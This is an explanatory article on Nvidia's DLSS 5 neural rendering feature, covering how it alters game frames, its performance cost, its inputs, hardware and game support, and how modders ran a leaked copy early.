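# Nvidia DLSS 5: what it does, what it costs and how to judge it

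## What Nvidia released on September 3, 2026

DLSS 5 is an AI model for PC games that redraws the lighting and materials in each frame after the game has rendered it. Nvidia, which designs GeForce graphics cards, released it at 9pm Pacific Time on September 3, 2026. It was already September 4 in Europe, so German coverage such as SecurityDog's *Nvidia macht DLSS 5 bald doppelt so schnell* (2026) gives that date.

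Nvidia released DLSS 5 for one game, NBA 2K27, a basketball simulation developed by Visual Concepts and published by 2K. It supported the GeForce RTX 50 Series, a generation of desktop cards and laptops whose top model, the RTX 5090, dates from 2025. Subscribers to GeForce NOW Ultimate could also use it. GeForce NOW is Nvidia's streaming service, which runs games in a data center and sends the picture to the player over the internet. Nvidia says in its release statement that the Ultimate tier's machines have the power of an RTX 5080, the second-fastest card of the series. Players with their own card first had to install a new driver, the software that connects the card to Windows and to games. An option called DLSS Neural Rendering then appeared in the game's menu. Players can only switch it on or off, because the studio controls the finer settings. NBA 2K27 was still the only supported game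 the next day, according to Tom's Hardware's *DLSS 5 officially launches inside NBA 2K27, limited to RTX 50-series GPUs*.

DLSS, short for Deep Learning Super Sampling, is Nvidia's name for a family of AI graphics features. DLSS 5 adds a new, optional feature to that family, which Nvidia calls 3D-Guided Neural Rendering. It does not replace the older features in DLSS 4.5, and a studio can combine them with it or leave them out. Thurrott's *NVIDIA DLSS 5 to Launch on RTX 50 Series GPUs*, however, introduces DLSS 5 as the latest version of those older features.

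### How a game draws a frame

A game shows motion as a rapid series of still pictures called frames. The game engine, the program that runs the game's world, builds each frame from scratch using a description of a three-dimensional scene. The shapes in that scene, such as an athlete, a ball and a court, are its geometry, and each is a mesh of small triangles. The engine wraps images called textures around those meshes. One texture holds the color of a jersey, and another might store how rough or shiny the ball's leather is at each point. Before every frame, the engine moves the meshes (an arm rises, the ball leaves the hand) and positions the camera.

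Rasterization turns the triangles into pixels. The graphics chip projects each triangle onto the screen and works out which pixels it covers. Where two triangles overlap, it keeps the one nearer the camera. A small program called a shader then computes the color of each pixel from the texture, the angle of the surface and the lights in the scene. This is fast because the chip can process each triangle separately. But it also means that the chip draws a triangle in the floor without any information about the player standing on it, so shadows and reflections need additional techniques, many of them approximations.

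Ray tracing computes those effects more directly. The chip follows a straight line from a point on a surface into the scene and finds the first thing the line hits. If a line toward a lamp hits an obstacle, the point is in shadow. A line that bounces off the polished court hits whatever the court should reflect. Many games rasterize the basic picture and trace rays only for a few such effects. Path tracing follows light through several bounces, so one method covers shadows, reflections and the tint that a red jersey casts on a white one. It needs many paths for every pixel because each path takes a partly random direction, and the picture looks speckled if there are too few.

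A game that uses DLSS 5 still does all of this work. Conventional rendering establishes the scene, and the neural network alters the result (Peddie, 2026, *DLSS 5 moves AI into rendering*).

### Frame rate and frame time

Players usually measure speed as a frame rate, in frames per second. For working out what a feature costs, the frame time is more useful: the number of milliseconds that one frame takes. Each converts into the other by the same division:

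frame time in milliseconds = 1,000 ÷ frames per second

At 60 frames per second, a game has about 16.7 milliseconds per frame to do everything described above. A 4K screen has 3,840 by 2,160 pixels, so the game has to fill 8.3 million pixels in that time.

Frame times add up and frame rates do not, which makes the same feature look cheap in one game and expensive in another. Suppose that some new effect takes 5 milliseconds per frame, a figure chosen only for the arithmetic:

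| Frame rate before | Frame time before | Frame time with 5 ms added | Frame rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 33.3 ms | 38.3 ms | 26 |
| 60 | 16.7 ms | 21.7 ms | 46 |
| 120 | 8.3 ms | 13.3 ms | 75 |
| 240 | 4.2 ms | 9.2 ms | 109 |

The slow game loses 4 frames per second and the fastest loses 131, although the graphics chip does the same extra work per frame in both.

Film studios have no such limit. When Nvidia announced DLSS 5 in March, it said that one photorealistic film frame takes minutes to hours to render, and in September it said hours or even days. One hour is 216,000 times as long as a sixtieth of a second. Nvidia estimates that the computing power of its GeForce line grew 375,000-fold between 2001 and 2025, so the gap is comparable to nearly all of that growth. The comparison is rough, since film studios render on servers rather than a GeForce card, but it helps explain why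 Nvidia does not expect to reach film quality through added speed alone.

Nvidia also argues that developers simplify their scenes to keep within the time limit. They use plainer shapes instead of separate strands of hair and leave out the layers that give skin depth. Even an unlimited number of rays would not restore this detail. Nvidia's solution is a network that has learned from the physical world how light behaves in real hair and skin, and that adds the missing detail to the picture. Nvidia is promoting its own product, but its point about simplified scenes holds. The argument leaves open whether the network's hair matches what the game's artists would have made with more time.

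### The earlier DLSS features

Nvidia introduced DLSS in September 2018 with the RTX 20 Series. The neural networks behind DLSS run on Tensor Cores, parts of the graphics chip that Nvidia built for such calculations. By March 2026 the company counted more than 750 games with some form of DLSS. Until September 2026, DLSS features raised the frame rate or cleaned up the image.

Super Resolution, the oldest of them, has the game render each frame with fewer pixels than the output resolution, the number of pixels sent to the screen, and then enlarges the frame with a neural network. At the Performance setting, a game with 4K output renders 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, a quarter of the total. Much of the missing detail comes from earlier frames. The engine shifts its viewpoint by a fraction of a pixel each time, so successive frames sample slightly different points of the same surface. The network aligns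 these samples using motion vectors, data from the engine on how far each pixel has moved since the last frame. Where the alignment fails, a moving object leaves a faint trail, called ghosting. Nvidia (2026) listed reduced ghosting among the improvements in the current version, DLSS 4.5, which it launched at the CES trade show at the start of the year.

DLAA applies the same sort of network at full resolution. It smooths the jagged edges that appear where a slanted line crosses a grid of pixels. Since the game still renders every pixel, DLAA saves no work and adds a little processing time. It is a small precedent for DLSS 5 because players turn it on to improve the picture, even though it slows the game.

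Frame Generation creates whole frames and inserts them between the rendered ones. Its highest setting, 6X, adds up to five for each frame the game draws, so a game that renders 60 frames per second can display 360. Motion looks smoother, but the controls do not become six times as responsive, because the inserted frames contain no new input from the player. It therefore matters whether a quoted frame rate is the rendered rate, which counts only the frames the game draws, or the displayed rate, which also counts the inserted ones.

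Ray Reconstruction cleans up the speckles that ray tracing and path tracing leave behind when a game can trace only a few rays per pixel. It uses a neural network trained to estimate the clean lighting from the noisy samples, instead of filters that programmers adjust by hand. Nvidia released the current version at Gamescom in August 2026, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils DLSS 4.5 Ray Reconstruction for PC gaming graphics*.

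Nvidia says DLSS 4.5 can draw 23 of every 24 pixels on the screen with AI. The figure combines two of these features. With Super Resolution in Performance mode, the game renders a quarter of the pixels in a frame, and with 6X Frame Generation it renders one frame in six, so it renders one twenty-fourth of the pixels overall.

### How DLSS 5 differs

The older DLSS features are designed to match a picture that the game already defines. For Super Resolution, that picture is the frame the engine would have drawn at full resolution, which a tester can render and compare with the output. For Ray Reconstruction, it is the same scene rendered with far more rays. TechSpot's *Modders got Nvidia's controversial DLSS 5 running early* (2026) distinguishes these earlier features, which reconstruct a game's original graphics, from neural rendering, which introduces new detail. Nvidia similarly describes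 the change as a step from reconstructing scene data to generating lighting and materials that developers had to leave out.

In NBA 2K27, the new detail appears mostly on people. Nvidia's examples include light passing through a player's ears, warmer skin under the arena lamps, and sharper shadows beneath the nose and chin and along the collar. The studio scanned the athletes' faces to get their shapes, and Nvidia says DLSS 5 doesn't change those shapes. There is no full-quality original to compare the new detail with, which is a large part of why people argue about it.

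The other difference is speed. The DLSS 5 pass, in which the network processes one frame, adds to the rendering time and so lengthens the frame time. This is hard to see in Nvidia's launch figures. For an RTX 5090 at 4K, the company advertised 370 frames per second with DLSS on and 240 with it off, but the 370 depends on 6X Frame Generation and on Super Resolution, which enlarges the picture from 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. Dividing 370 by six gives about 62 rendered frames per second. The time per rendered frame therefore rose from 4.2 milliseconds to about 16.2, even though the game was drawing only a quarter of the pixels.

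The 12 extra milliseconds don't isolate the time DLSS 5 takes, because Frame Generation also adds time and Super Resolution saves some. Peddie noted just before the launch that Nvidia had not published a comparison that changed only DLSS 5. Still, DLSS 5 almost certainly slows rendering. When modders put a leaked and probably unfinished copy into another game, Control, one RTX 5090 fell from 91 to 50 frames per second at 4K, or from 11 to 20 milliseconds per frame. TechSpot's *This Is How DLSS 5 Actually Performs (According to Nvidia)* also considered rendered rather than advertised frame rates and called the feature exceptionally demanding. Most players know DLSS as a setting that makes games run faster, but DLSS 5 changes the picture at the expense of speed.

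### Timeline

All dates are in 2026.

- March 16: Nvidia (2026) announced DLSS 5 for the fall, and many players likened the altered faces in its demonstration to social media filters.
- July: Nvidia demonstrated the controls for developers at SIGGRAPH, a computer graphics conference, as covered on July 21 in TechSpot's *Nvidia is giving developers more control over DLSS 5* (2026).
- August 27: TechSpot reported that data miners had found what appeared to be the DLSS 5 file in the early-access version of NBA 2K27.
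- September 3: Nvidia released DLSS 5 in NBA 2K27.
- October 16: This was the date in Nvidia's *DLSS 5 Comes To Hogwarts Legacy & RTX Spark* (2026) for a new model in NBA 2K27, nearly twice as fast according to TechSpot's *DLSS 5 Just Got a Lot Faster, but Is It Worth Using?*.
- October 23: Nvidia planned to add DLSS 5 to RTX Remix, its toolkit for reworking older games, according to SecurityDog.
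- November 5: Hogwarts Legacy received DLSS 5 in a free update, according to GAMINGbible's *Hogwarts Legacy drops surprise free update* (2026).
- Mid-November and November 23: Nvidia planned to follow with War Thunder and then Where Winds Meet, according to SecurityDog (2026), in *Hogwarts Legacy holt sich DLSS 5, nur nicht jede Grafikkarte darf mit*.

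## How DLSS 5 changes a frame

DLSS 5 starts from a picture that is already complete. Consider one frame of NBA 2K27 at the settings behind Nvidia's advertised 370 frames per second: a 4K screen, Super Resolution in Performance mode and 6X Frame Generation. The frame goes through four steps:

1. The game renders it at 1,920 by 1,080 pixels and records the motion vectors.
2. Super Resolution enlarges it to 3,840 by 2,160 pixels.
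3. The DLSS 5 pass takes the enlarged frame and the motion vectors and produces a frame of the same size with different lighting and materials.
4. Frame Generation inserts its extra frames between this frame and the next one.

Nvidia calls DLSS 5 the final rendering stage but does not say where it runs relative to the other DLSS features, so part of this order is an inference. Super Resolution almost certainly comes first. Nvidia confirmed to the YouTuber Daniel Owen by email that the network takes a two-dimensional frame and motion vectors, and Notebookcheck describes that frame as the screen output. Nvidia also says that speed is particularly difficult to achieve at 4K output, whereas a pass before Super Resolution would have only a quarter of those pixels to process.

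Frame Generation has to run after DLSS 5 because there isn't enough time for DLSS 5 to process every displayed frame. At 370 displayed frames per second, a new frame appears every 2.7 milliseconds, but the leaked copy that modders ran in Control added about 9 milliseconds per frame on the same model of card. DLSS 5 must therefore run once per rendered frame, about 62 times a second. Peddie assumes the same when he divides Nvidia's figures by six. The inserted frames then take their lighting, including any mistakes in it, from the changed frames on either side.

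With both features switched off, the game renders every pixel itself and the DLSS 5 pass delivers the frame that goes to the screen.

### What the network receives

According to the abstract of Nvidia's technical paper *DLSS 5*, the network receives the current rendered frame during play, along with motion vectors, a "temporal state" carried over from earlier frames, and values the studio has set to direct the result.

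In the launch statement, Nvidia also says that it trained the network to recognize surface albedo, surface normals and detailed lighting. This list is easy to misread because game engines commonly keep such data in a G-buffer (geometry buffer), a stack of images in which each pixel stores a property of the surface instead of a finished color. The table shows what these properties are and whether the network gets them from the game.

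| Data | What it records at each pixel | Does the game supply it to DLSS 5? |
|---|---|---|
| Color | The finished red, green and blue values | Yes |
| Motion vectors | How far the surface has moved since the last frame | Yes |
| Albedo | The surface's own color, without light or shadow | No |
| Normals | The direction the surface faces | No |
| Lighting | The light that reaches the surface | No, except as part of the finished color |
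| Depth | The distance from the camera | No |
| Roughness and metalness | How blurred and how metallic the reflections are | No |

Published accounts disagree about the lower rows. Peddie writes that the inputs can include albedo, normals, depth, roughness and metalness. Tom's Hardware, in its March preview from Nvidia's GTC conference, says the inputs include color and motion vectors but are not limited to them. But Nvidia's Jacob Freeman told Owen that the network takes only the two-dimensional frame and the motion vectors, according to TweakTown's *DLSS 5 only takes 2D rendered frames and motion vectors as input*. The abstract is consistent with Freeman's answer. It mentions the renderer's scene description only in connection with training, and the extra inputs it names, the temporal state and the studio's settings, do not include a G-buffer. Nvidia's marketing probably caused some of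 the confusion, since the launch statement refers to a rendered frame "complete with its artist-designed geometry, textures, and lighting buffers".

Why does it matter whether the network receives the albedo or has to infer it? For a matte surface, a simple model of shading is:

brightness of the pixel = albedo × incoming light

Suppose a pixel on a jersey has a brightness of 0.2, which is the jersey's albedo multiplied by the light falling on it. The jersey could be white (albedo 0.8) in dim light (0.25), or gray (albedo 0.2) in full light (1.0). If the game supplied the albedo, the network could divide the brightness by it to get the exact light. Because the game supplies the finished color but not the albedo, the network has to infer both values from the surroundings, such as the edge of a shadow across the chest or a white number printed on the same cloth. These clues are usually enough,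 but when they are missing or misleading, the network can get the material wrong, even though the game had the right value in memory.

Training is meant to make such errors rare. During training, Nvidia uses the renderer's data to check the generated picture against the scene that the developers built. A network that turned white jerseys gray would score badly and be adjusted. The inputs Nvidia lists don't allow the same check during play.

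A game could give DLSS 5 more than color and motion vectors. Nvidia's research on DLSS 4 Frame Generation lists depth and masks among the data that a game can provide and an ordinary video cannot. Using only color and motion vectors is probably more convenient, because a game with Super Resolution already supplies both, whereas engines differ in how they store materials.

### The same input, the same output

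Most programs that make pictures from a text prompt use diffusion. In training, software adds random noise to photographs and a neural network learns to remove it. To create a new image, the network starts from pure noise and removes it over many steps, guided by the prompt. Each run starts from different noise, so it produces a different picture. Nvidia gives the example of entering the same prompt ten times and getting ten different results. An artist can choose the best one, but in a game running at 60 frames per second, this variation would change an athlete's face from one frame to the next.

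DLSS 5 belongs to the same family. Andreadis (2026), in *DLSS 5 was trained to 'preserve artistic intent'*, says that it isn't a generative AI model, but Nvidia's abstract calls it a one-step diffusion model and a "generative rendering stage". What distinguishes it from an image generator is that the rendered frame takes the place of the prompt, and that the process is deterministic: the same input always gives the same output. Indie Games Devel's *When two gameplays are no longer the same game* describes a general way to achieve this, which is to fix the seed, the number from which a computer derives its "random" noise. Whatever method Nvidia uses, the pass then behaves like a mathematical function:

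(new frame, new state) = F(rendered frame, motion vectors, old state, settings)

Determinism here means that F gives the same output when all its inputs, including the old state, are the same. The same rendered frame could therefore come out slightly differently depending on whether the camera reached it from the left or the right. The launch statement refers more loosely to consistent outputs for identical input frames.

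Determinism also guarantees neither stability nor fidelity to the original image. Suppose a deterministic filter adds a glow to a face whenever its brightness exceeds 0.5. If an athlete runs under the lamps and the brightness moves from 0.499 to 0.501 and back, the glow switches on and off, and the picture flickers. A filter that paints a moustache on every face, in the right place in every frame, is deterministic and stable, but it isn't faithful to the original.

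Nvidia's first demonstration had an example of the last problem. Thacker (2026), in *NVIDIA unveils DLSS 5*, compared the published images from EA Sports FC, a football game, and found that folds in the players' shirts and people in the stadium behind them had changed position. A program could reproduce the same wrong folds every time. The images date from March, and Nvidia has since replaced the model, so they are weak evidence of how often the current one makes such changes.

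### Keeping the picture steady

Many video generators process all the frames of a clip together in one batch, so the network can adjust an early frame to fit a later one, and a face stays the same from beginning to end. A game can't work this way because the later frames don't exist yet; they depend on what the player does next. Waiting for them would delay the game's response to the controls. At 60 frames per second, a batch of 16 frames would hold back its first frame for 15 frame times, or a quarter of a second, before the network started processing.

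DLSS 5 takes in one frame and outputs one frame. Nvidia calls the process causal, meaning that each output frame can depend on the current and earlier frames but never on later ones. According to Nvidia's abstract, a temporal state passes information from one frame to the next. If that is right, Peddie's description of each frame as independently processed is too strong. The motion vectors show where each surface was in the previous frame. If the network gave a player's cheek a certain warmth in that frame, and the cheek has since moved 12 pixels to the left, the network can apply the same warmth at the new position.

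Reusing lighting from earlier frames is hard in two situations. When an arm swings aside and uncovers a spectator, the spectator's face doesn't appear in the frames just before, so the network has to produce its lighting from scratch. The second difficulty is that motion vectors follow surfaces, and light often moves differently. The highlight on a spinning basketball stays roughly where it is, under the lamp, while the leather turns beneath it, so a network that moved the highlight with the leather would put it in the wrong place.

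Memory also carries a risk, because a network that builds on its earlier results can pass a small error into the next frame, where it can grow. Researchers who generate long videos call this error accumulation, and *RGBX-Next* (2026), a system that produces images and video from G-buffers, includes several components to reduce it. Nvidia says DLSS 5 eliminates shimmering and drift, even while the player moves, but TweakTown noted ghosting in Nvidia's promotional footage in March. Still images can't show whether the released version has these problems, because a flickering ear looks fine in any single screenshot.

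### One step instead of fifty

Removing noise over many steps takes too long for a game. *Generative World Renderer at the Speed of Play* (2026) describes a diffusion model that turned G-buffers into finished frames in 50 steps, which took up most of the computing time. At 60 frames per second, each step would have to finish in a third of a millisecond, even if the game itself needed no time. The researchers trained a faster version, AlayaRenderer-Flash, that needs four steps.

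Four steps are still a lot. According to *Matrix-Game 4.0* (2026), AlayaRenderer-Flash produces 31.5 frames per second at 832 by 448 pixels on an H200, one of Nvidia's data center chips. A 4K frame has 22 times as many pixels. AlayaRenderer-Flash creates the shading of the whole picture and also follows text prompts, while DLSS 5 alters shading that the game has already done, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. But it shows how far such methods were from running in a 4K game on a home PC. In February 2026, a month before Nvidia's announcement, *Neural Image Space Tessellation effect* (2026) cited the delay from repeated steps as a reason to avoid generative models in real-time graphics.

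Nvidia's network processes each frame in a single step and works in pixel space, meaning directly on the pixels. Many diffusion models instead compress the picture, remove noise from the compressed version and then expand it again. Compression reduces the computation in each step, but the conversion takes time; *Generative World Renderer at the Speed of Play* lists the final expansion among its bottlenecks. A network that runs only one step gains less from compression, and working directly on the pixels avoids the risk of losing fine detail, such as lettering on a jersey, in the conversion. Even so, the network Nvidia showed in March needed a second RTX 5090 to itself. By September one card could run both the game and the network, and the October model nearly doubled the speed again.

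### A backlit ear

An ear with a lamp behind it is a good test of what the network adds, because real ears glow in this position and simple game ears don't. The usual formula for matte surfaces is:

brightness = albedo × light × cos(angle)

The angle is between the surface normal and the direction to the lamp. When the lamp is behind the ear, the angle for the side facing the camera exceeds 90 degrees, the cosine is negative, and the game sets the result to zero. The ear stays dark except for any light from the front.

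In a real ear lit from behind, light enters at the back, scatters many times under the skin and leaves at the front, which is called subsurface scattering. The glow is red because blood and tissue absorb blue light more strongly than red. The share of light that gets through is roughly e^(−d/L), where d is the thickness of the ear and L is a distance that depends on the color. For example, if the ear is 3 millimeters thick and L is 2 millimeters for red and 0.5 millimeters for blue (illustrative values), about 22 percent of the red light gets through and 0.25 percent of the blue. If the ear is twice as thick, the red share drops to about 5 percent.

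A game can simulate this, and many games use an approximation that takes little computation. The engine needs the thickness of the ear, the position and strength of the lamp, and values for how the skin absorbs light. DLSS 5 has none of these numbers. According to Nvidia, the network recognizes skin, hair and fabric from a single frame, and also whether the light comes from the front, from behind or from an overcast sky. Here the frame shows an ear-like shape, a bright rim around the head and a face in shadow. The network learned from real-world images that ears in such a position tend to glow red at the thin edge, so it adds a red glow there.

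The result may look better than the game's own approximation, and may even be closer to the truth, but it is an estimate of how such an ear usually looks. Suppose two characters look identical in the rendered frame, but one has ears of normal thickness and the other has a solid rubber ear. A simulation would make the normal ear glow and leave the rubber one dark. DLSS 5 is deterministic, so given the same history and settings, it would treat both ears alike and get at least one of them wrong.

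Hair shows how such an estimate can go beyond lighting. A lamp behind real hair lights up the loose strands at its edge, which a game's simplified hair often lacks. A network can produce that glow only by drawing something for the light to catch. TweakTown reports that Owen found hair and facial details in Nvidia's March footage that were absent from the original character models. Nvidia replied that the underlying geometry had not changed. That is true of the game's meshes, which DLSS 5 cannot access, but the final image can still contain added detail.

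### Why better lighting helps

Nvidia says that DLSS 5 improves games with ordinary rasterized lighting, and that ray-traced or path-traced lighting gives much more accurate results. The results differ because the network can infer the lighting only from the current frame and what it has retained from earlier ones. If the game has traced the shadow under an athlete's chin, the shadow's direction and softness indicate the lamp's position and size. Without that shadow, the network has to place one itself, and several positions might look equally natural.

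The network can't infer some missing details. If a polished court should reflect a banner hanging above the top edge of the screen, a ray-traced frame contains the reflection because the rays reached the banner. In a frame without that reflection, the network can make the floor shinier, but it can't reproduce the words on the banner because they aren't in its input. Peddie says more generally that the model can't turn incomplete reflection data into a physically accurate reflection, and that low-resolution textures and crude shapes stay that way.

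Thacker found the March results most noticeable in games whose original image had less detail, such as EA Sports FC, the game in which he saw the shirt folds move. The network has to fill in more of a less detailed frame, with less information to work from, so a large change is not necessarily a good one.

### Earlier research

Researchers were using neural networks to make game graphics look like photographs years before DLSS 5. *Enhancing Photorealism Enhancement* (Stephan Richter, Hassan Abu AlHaija and Vladlen Koltun, 2021) trained a network on frames from Grand Theft Auto V and photographs of real streets, mostly in German cities. The network altered the game's roads, cars and vegetation to look more like those in the photographs. Along with each frame, it received G-buffers, which contain data on the scene's geometry and materials. As with DLSS 5, the game rendered a complete frame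 and a network then made it more realistic.

Nvidia researchers took another approach in *DiffusionRenderer: Neural Inverse and Forward Rendering with Video Diffusion Models* (Liang et al., 2025). Its inverse renderer estimates G-buffers, such as albedo and normals, from a video. Its forward renderer generates a realistic video from G-buffers and a description of the lighting. A user can therefore film a scene, extract its materials and show it under different lighting. The forward renderer doesn't need a finished picture from a game, so it is more of a replacement for shading than an addition to it.

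When DLSS 5 recognizes skin or works out where the light comes from, it must do something close to estimating materials from a picture. DiffusionRenderer produces the G-buffers as images that people can look at and correct, while DLSS 5 keeps any such estimates inside the network and outputs the finished frame. *Matrix-Game 4.0* groups DLSS 5 with both projects as examples of neural rendering, without saying that one led to another. The resemblance doesn't show that Nvidia built DLSS 5 from either project.

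### What Nvidia has disclosed about the model

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia doubles DLSS 5 performance, reduces 4K VRAM usage by 20%* reports that the October version of the network has about 118 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. That is 24 percent fewer than the September version, which therefore had roughly 155 million. If the work per frame is proportional to the number of parameters, this reduction is too small to double the speed by itself. Nvidia credits improvements to the pipeline as well as to the model.

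Nvidia's abstract describes the architecture of DLSS 5 only as a one-step diffusion model that operates on pixels. Peddie calls it a diffusion transformer. A transformer is a network that weighs each part of its input against other parts, which would let the position of a lamp in one corner of the frame affect a face in another. Neither account gives the number of layers or how much of the frame the network processes at once. The abstract also doesn't specify what the temporal state contains or how many frames back it reaches.

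Nvidia has said least about the training images. Thacker assumed in March that Nvidia had used game graphics. According to the abstract, the network learned what looks realistic from "real-world visual data", and scene data from a renderer kept it faithful to the game, so the training must have involved both kinds of material. The abstract and launch statement don't name the photo or video collections, give their size or describe the people in them. The missing description of the people is the most serious omission because the network adjusts faces. TweakTown warns that a network trained mainly on flawless faces could push every character toward the same standard. A list of Nvidia's training images would help show how likely that is.

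## Which PCs and games can run it

To run DLSS 5 on their own PC, players need a GeForce RTX 50 card or laptop, or an Nvidia RTX Spark machine. They also need a game whose studio has added the feature. Studios had added it to four games by early December 2026. Modders have also run DLSS 5 on older cards and in many other games, without support from Nvidia or the studios.

### Hardware and driver

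Nvidia supports DLSS 5 on every card in the RTX 50 Series, but that doesn't guarantee a playable frame rate. The company says only that "virtually all" RTX 50 owners can play NBA 2K27 with DLSS 5 at 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. In TechSpot's test, the RTX 5050, the slowest card in the series, stayed below 60 frames per second at that resolution even on the game's Low preset.

NBA 2K27 also needs GeForce Game Ready Driver 616.64 or newer. Nvidia released that version with DLSS 5 and has continued to release drivers alongside new DLSS 5 games, so installing the latest one is simplest.

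RTX Spark is a separate Nvidia line of PCs that includes laptops. Nvidia announced DLSS 5 for it in October, and Multiplayer.it's *NVIDIA DLSS 5 arriva in Hogwarts Legacy a War Thunder* (2026) lists RTX Spark among the platforms for Hogwarts Legacy. Support in NBA 2K27 is less clear because its publisher, 2K, names only RTX 50 chips in its undated instructions, perhaps because it wrote them before October. Nvidia advertises up to 300 frames per second for Hogwarts Legacy at 4K, but that figure comes from an RTX 5090 and doesn't show how fast the game would run on an RTX Spark laptop.

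GeForce NOW renders games on a server, so the player's device needs neither an RTX card nor a new driver. Nvidia says this works on PCs, Macs, handhelds, mobile devices and TVs. Players need the Ultimate tier and have to be in a region where Nvidia rather than a partner company runs the service.

### Turning it on in NBA 2K27

On a PC with an RTX 50 card, the steps are:

1. Install driver 616.64 or a newer one from the Nvidia app or Nvidia's website.
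2. Start NBA 2K27, open Features in the main menu and select Video Settings.
3. Turn on DLSS Neural Rendering.
4. Choose settings for Super Resolution, Frame Generation and Reflex, an Nvidia feature that shortens the delay between pressing a button and seeing the effect.

The F9 key then switches DLSS 5 on and off during games and replays, so players can compare a scene with and without it without returning to the menu. 2K says the feature is optional and suggests turning it off if the game runs too slowly.

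Hogwarts Legacy has a similar switch, called Neural Rendering, but some of its other options have different names. According to Donanım Günlüğü's *DLSS 5 Kasım Ayında Hogwarts Legacy, War Thunder ve Where Winds Meet'e* (2026), Super Resolution is under "Upscale Type" and Reflex is under "Low Latency Mode". Players can add Ray Reconstruction when they use the game's ray-traced effects.

### Cards with 8GB of memory

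A graphics card's own memory (VRAM) holds the game's textures and meshes, the frame in progress and, with DLSS 5, the neural network. When VRAM is full, the card has to fetch data from the PC's main memory over a much slower connection, and the game can stutter.

TechSpot ran into this limit on the RTX 5060, which has 8GB. NBA 2K27 showed a memory warning until the testers reduced the graphics settings to Low. Players with 8GB cards may have to do the same, even though DLSS 5 gives better results when the game supplies a better picture.

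The network's parameters probably contribute little to the memory problem. The September version had roughly 155 million of them, which at one byte each would occupy 155 megabytes, or about 2 percent of the card's memory. The intermediate results probably need more, because each layer of the network produces maps of values that cover the whole picture. If the network had to hold 64 full-size maps (an invented number) at one byte per pixel, they would take up 531 megabytes at 4K but only 133 megabytes at 1,920 by 1,080. A lower output resolution therefore saves memory as well as time.

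TechSpot tested the September version. Tom's Hardware reported that the October model uses 20 percent less memory at 4K, so the warning may now appear less often.

Nvidia's launch requirements don't include a minimum amount of memory, and GPUs with the same name can have different amounts. The RTX 5060 Ti comes with either 8GB or 16GB, and TechSpot's results are for the 16GB version. The desktop RTX 5070 has 12GB, while the laptop chip of the same name launched with 8GB.

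### Games with official support

These four games had official support by early December 2026:

| Game | Developer | DLSS 5 available from | Named in Nvidia's March list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBA 2K27 | Visual Concepts | September 3 | No |
| Hogwarts Legacy | Avalanche Software | November 5 | Yes |
| War Thunder | Gaijin Entertainment | About November 12 | No |
| Where Winds Meet | Everstone Studio | November 23 in North America, November 24 elsewhere | Yes |

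The date for War Thunder, a free game about military vehicles, is approximate because reports from the same day differ. Nvidia had planned support for mid-November in an update called Eagle's Shadow. On November 12, Słomski (2026), in *DLSS 5 już w darmowym War Thunder. Teraz działa 10 razy szybciej*, reported that the game already had DLSS 5. That day, Nvidia's *A New Dawn in the Cloud* (2026) still listed it as coming to War Thunder on the GeForce NOW streaming service. The PC version may have arrived first. Streaming support had arrived by November 26, when Nvidia's *Come for the Games, Stay for the Community With GeForce NOW* (2026) announced it for Ultimate members.

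The dates for Where Winds Meet, a martial-arts game set in ancient China, come from the schedule Nvidia published in early November. On November 24, Nvidia (2026) released an interview with the developers about their use of DLSS 5, which fits that schedule.

It's less clear whether RTX Remix, the toolkit for older games, received DLSS 5 on October 23 as planned. On November 4, GamesRadar+'s *Official DLSS 5 support arrives in more games, including Hogwarts Legacy* still listed NBA 2K27 as the only officially supported game, but that count might not include a toolkit.

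Progress has been slow compared with what Nvidia announced in the spring. Nvidia's *New DLSS 4 Games, Plus DLSS 5 Announced At GTC 2026* (2026) named 15 games that would get the feature, and only Hogwarts Legacy and Where Winds Meet had it by early December. The other 13, grouped by publisher where one has several, were:

- Bethesda: Starfield and The Elder Scrolls IV: Oblivion Remastered
- NetEase: Sea of Remnants, Justice and Naraka: Bladepoint
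- NCSoft: Cinder City and AION 2
- Other publishers: Resident Evil Requiem, Assassin's Creed Shadows, Phantom Blade Zero, Delta Force, NTE: Neverness to Everness and Black State

TweakTown's *DLSS 5 is coming to Resident Evil Requiem, Hogwarts Legacy, Starfield* adds a sixteenth game, EA Sports FC, which Nvidia had shown running DLSS 5 but left off its own list. The three best-known examples from the March demonstration, Resident Evil Requiem, Starfield and EA Sports FC, therefore still had no official support.

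In March, Nvidia didn't give a separate date for each game, so the 13 aren't necessarily late. But the list is a poor guide for anyone buying a card for one particular game.

### The leak

DLSS 5 reached players before its official release. NBA 2K27 opened to early-access buyers on August 26, and modders almost immediately found a DLSS 5 file in the game's data, according to Andermahr in *Nvidia DLSS 5 in NBA 2K27 analyisert*. The file was a DLL (dynamic-link library), a package of code that other programs can load. NBA 2K27 didn't use the file yet, but the modders found a way to run DLSS 5 in other companies' games.

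Club386's *Nvidia DLSS 5 release date is now official* (2026) names Control, Cyberpunk 2077 and Kingdom Come: Deliverance II among the first games that modders changed. None of them was on Nvidia's March list. Nvidia announced the official release on September 1, six days after early access began.

The modders could move so quickly because a mod can pass DLSS 5 the color frames and motion vectors that a game already prepares for Super Resolution. Nvidia told Daniel Owen that the network needs nothing else from the game, which is consistent with how quickly the modders got three unrelated games working.

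Schilling reported in *Per Mod*, before the official launch, that a modified version of DLSS 5 ran on the RTX 40 Series. TechSpot reported that by launch day modders had it working on every generation of RTX card, back to the RTX 20 Series of 2018.

By November, GamesRadar+ was describing headlines about DLSS 5 in "all sorts of video games and applications". In principle, a mod can run DLSS 5 on the entire Windows desktop. But an ordinary program has no game engine to supply motion vectors, so the mod has to estimate movement from the picture or do without it. Without those vectors, the network loses an important means of keeping its lighting attached to moving objects. It would also process text, icons and photographs, which Nvidia didn't design it to handle.

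### FP8 and FP16

The older cards run DLSS 5 slowly partly because of the way the network stores numbers. A neural network spends most of its time multiplying and adding, and the chip has to fit each number into a fixed number of bits. FP stands for floating point, a binary version of scientific notation:

value = ± (1 + fraction) × 2^exponent

FP16 uses 16 bits: one for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the fraction. FP8 uses eight, and a common version has one for the sign, four for the exponent and three for the fraction. Three bits allow eight fractions, whereas ten allow 1,024. Between 0.25 and 0.5, this version of FP8 can represent values only in steps of 0.03125, so it stores 0.3 as 0.3125, an error of about 4 percent. FP16 stores it as roughly 0.30005.

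Neural networks can often tolerate such coarse rounding because each result adds up many products and the errors partly cancel. The lower precision means that an FP8 number takes half as much memory as an FP16 number, and Tensor Cores that support FP8 can calculate roughly twice as fast with it as with FP16.

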